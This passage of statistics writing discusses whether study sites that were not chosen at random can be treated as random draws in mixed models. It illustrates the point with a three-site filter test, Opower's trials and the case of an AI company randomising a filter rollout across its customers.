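Analysts often treat the sites in a study as random draws from a larger population, even though the sites weren't chosen at random. They do this when they fit a mixed model with a random effect for each site. Textbooks disagree about whether this is legitimate. Sterba (2009) contrasts a leading psychology text, according to which no statistical logic supports formal generalisation from purposely chosen samples, with another that allows it under certain conditions. Berk and Freedman are sceptical in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012), because statistical technique can't make up for not knowing how the data came about.

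The assumption is still useful because it adds the variation between sites to the standard error, as Hunter and colleagues require of any estimate meant to apply beyond the sites in the study. In the earlier three-site test, the filter's effects were −80, −40 and 0 points. For the tested conversations, the average effect of −40 points had a 95% interval from −61 to −19. If the sites are random draws from a population with a bell-shaped distribution of effects, the standard error of the average is $40/\sqrt3=23$ points. With only three sites, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from −139 to +59. A rate can't fall by 139 points, so the calculation mainly shows that three sites provide almost no information about sites in general.

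With more sites, the assumption can give a useful estimate of how much the result would have varied if the study had used other sites that entered it in the same way. The hypothetical population consists only of such sites, so if the tested sites volunteered, the interval does not account for differences between volunteers and other sites.

Opower's early trials show how misleading that can be. Suppose an analyst had treated the first ten sites as random draws and had known that the standard deviation of effects between sites was 0.45 percentage points, the value across all 111. The 95% interval around the average of 1.7% would have run from about 1.4% to 2.0%. Although this interval allows for variation between sites, the later average of 1.26% falls below it, because the early sites differed systematically from the later ones.

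Choosing sites at random would avoid this problem, but sites can refuse. Allcott recounts that researchers planning a national evaluation of American job training in the 1980s hoped to select sites at random. They approached 200, and 16 eventually agreed. An AI company, however, runs the software at every site. If its contracts allow, it can switch the filter on for all its customers in random order, so that every current site is in the study without having to volunteer. It would then only have to generalise to future customers and traffic.
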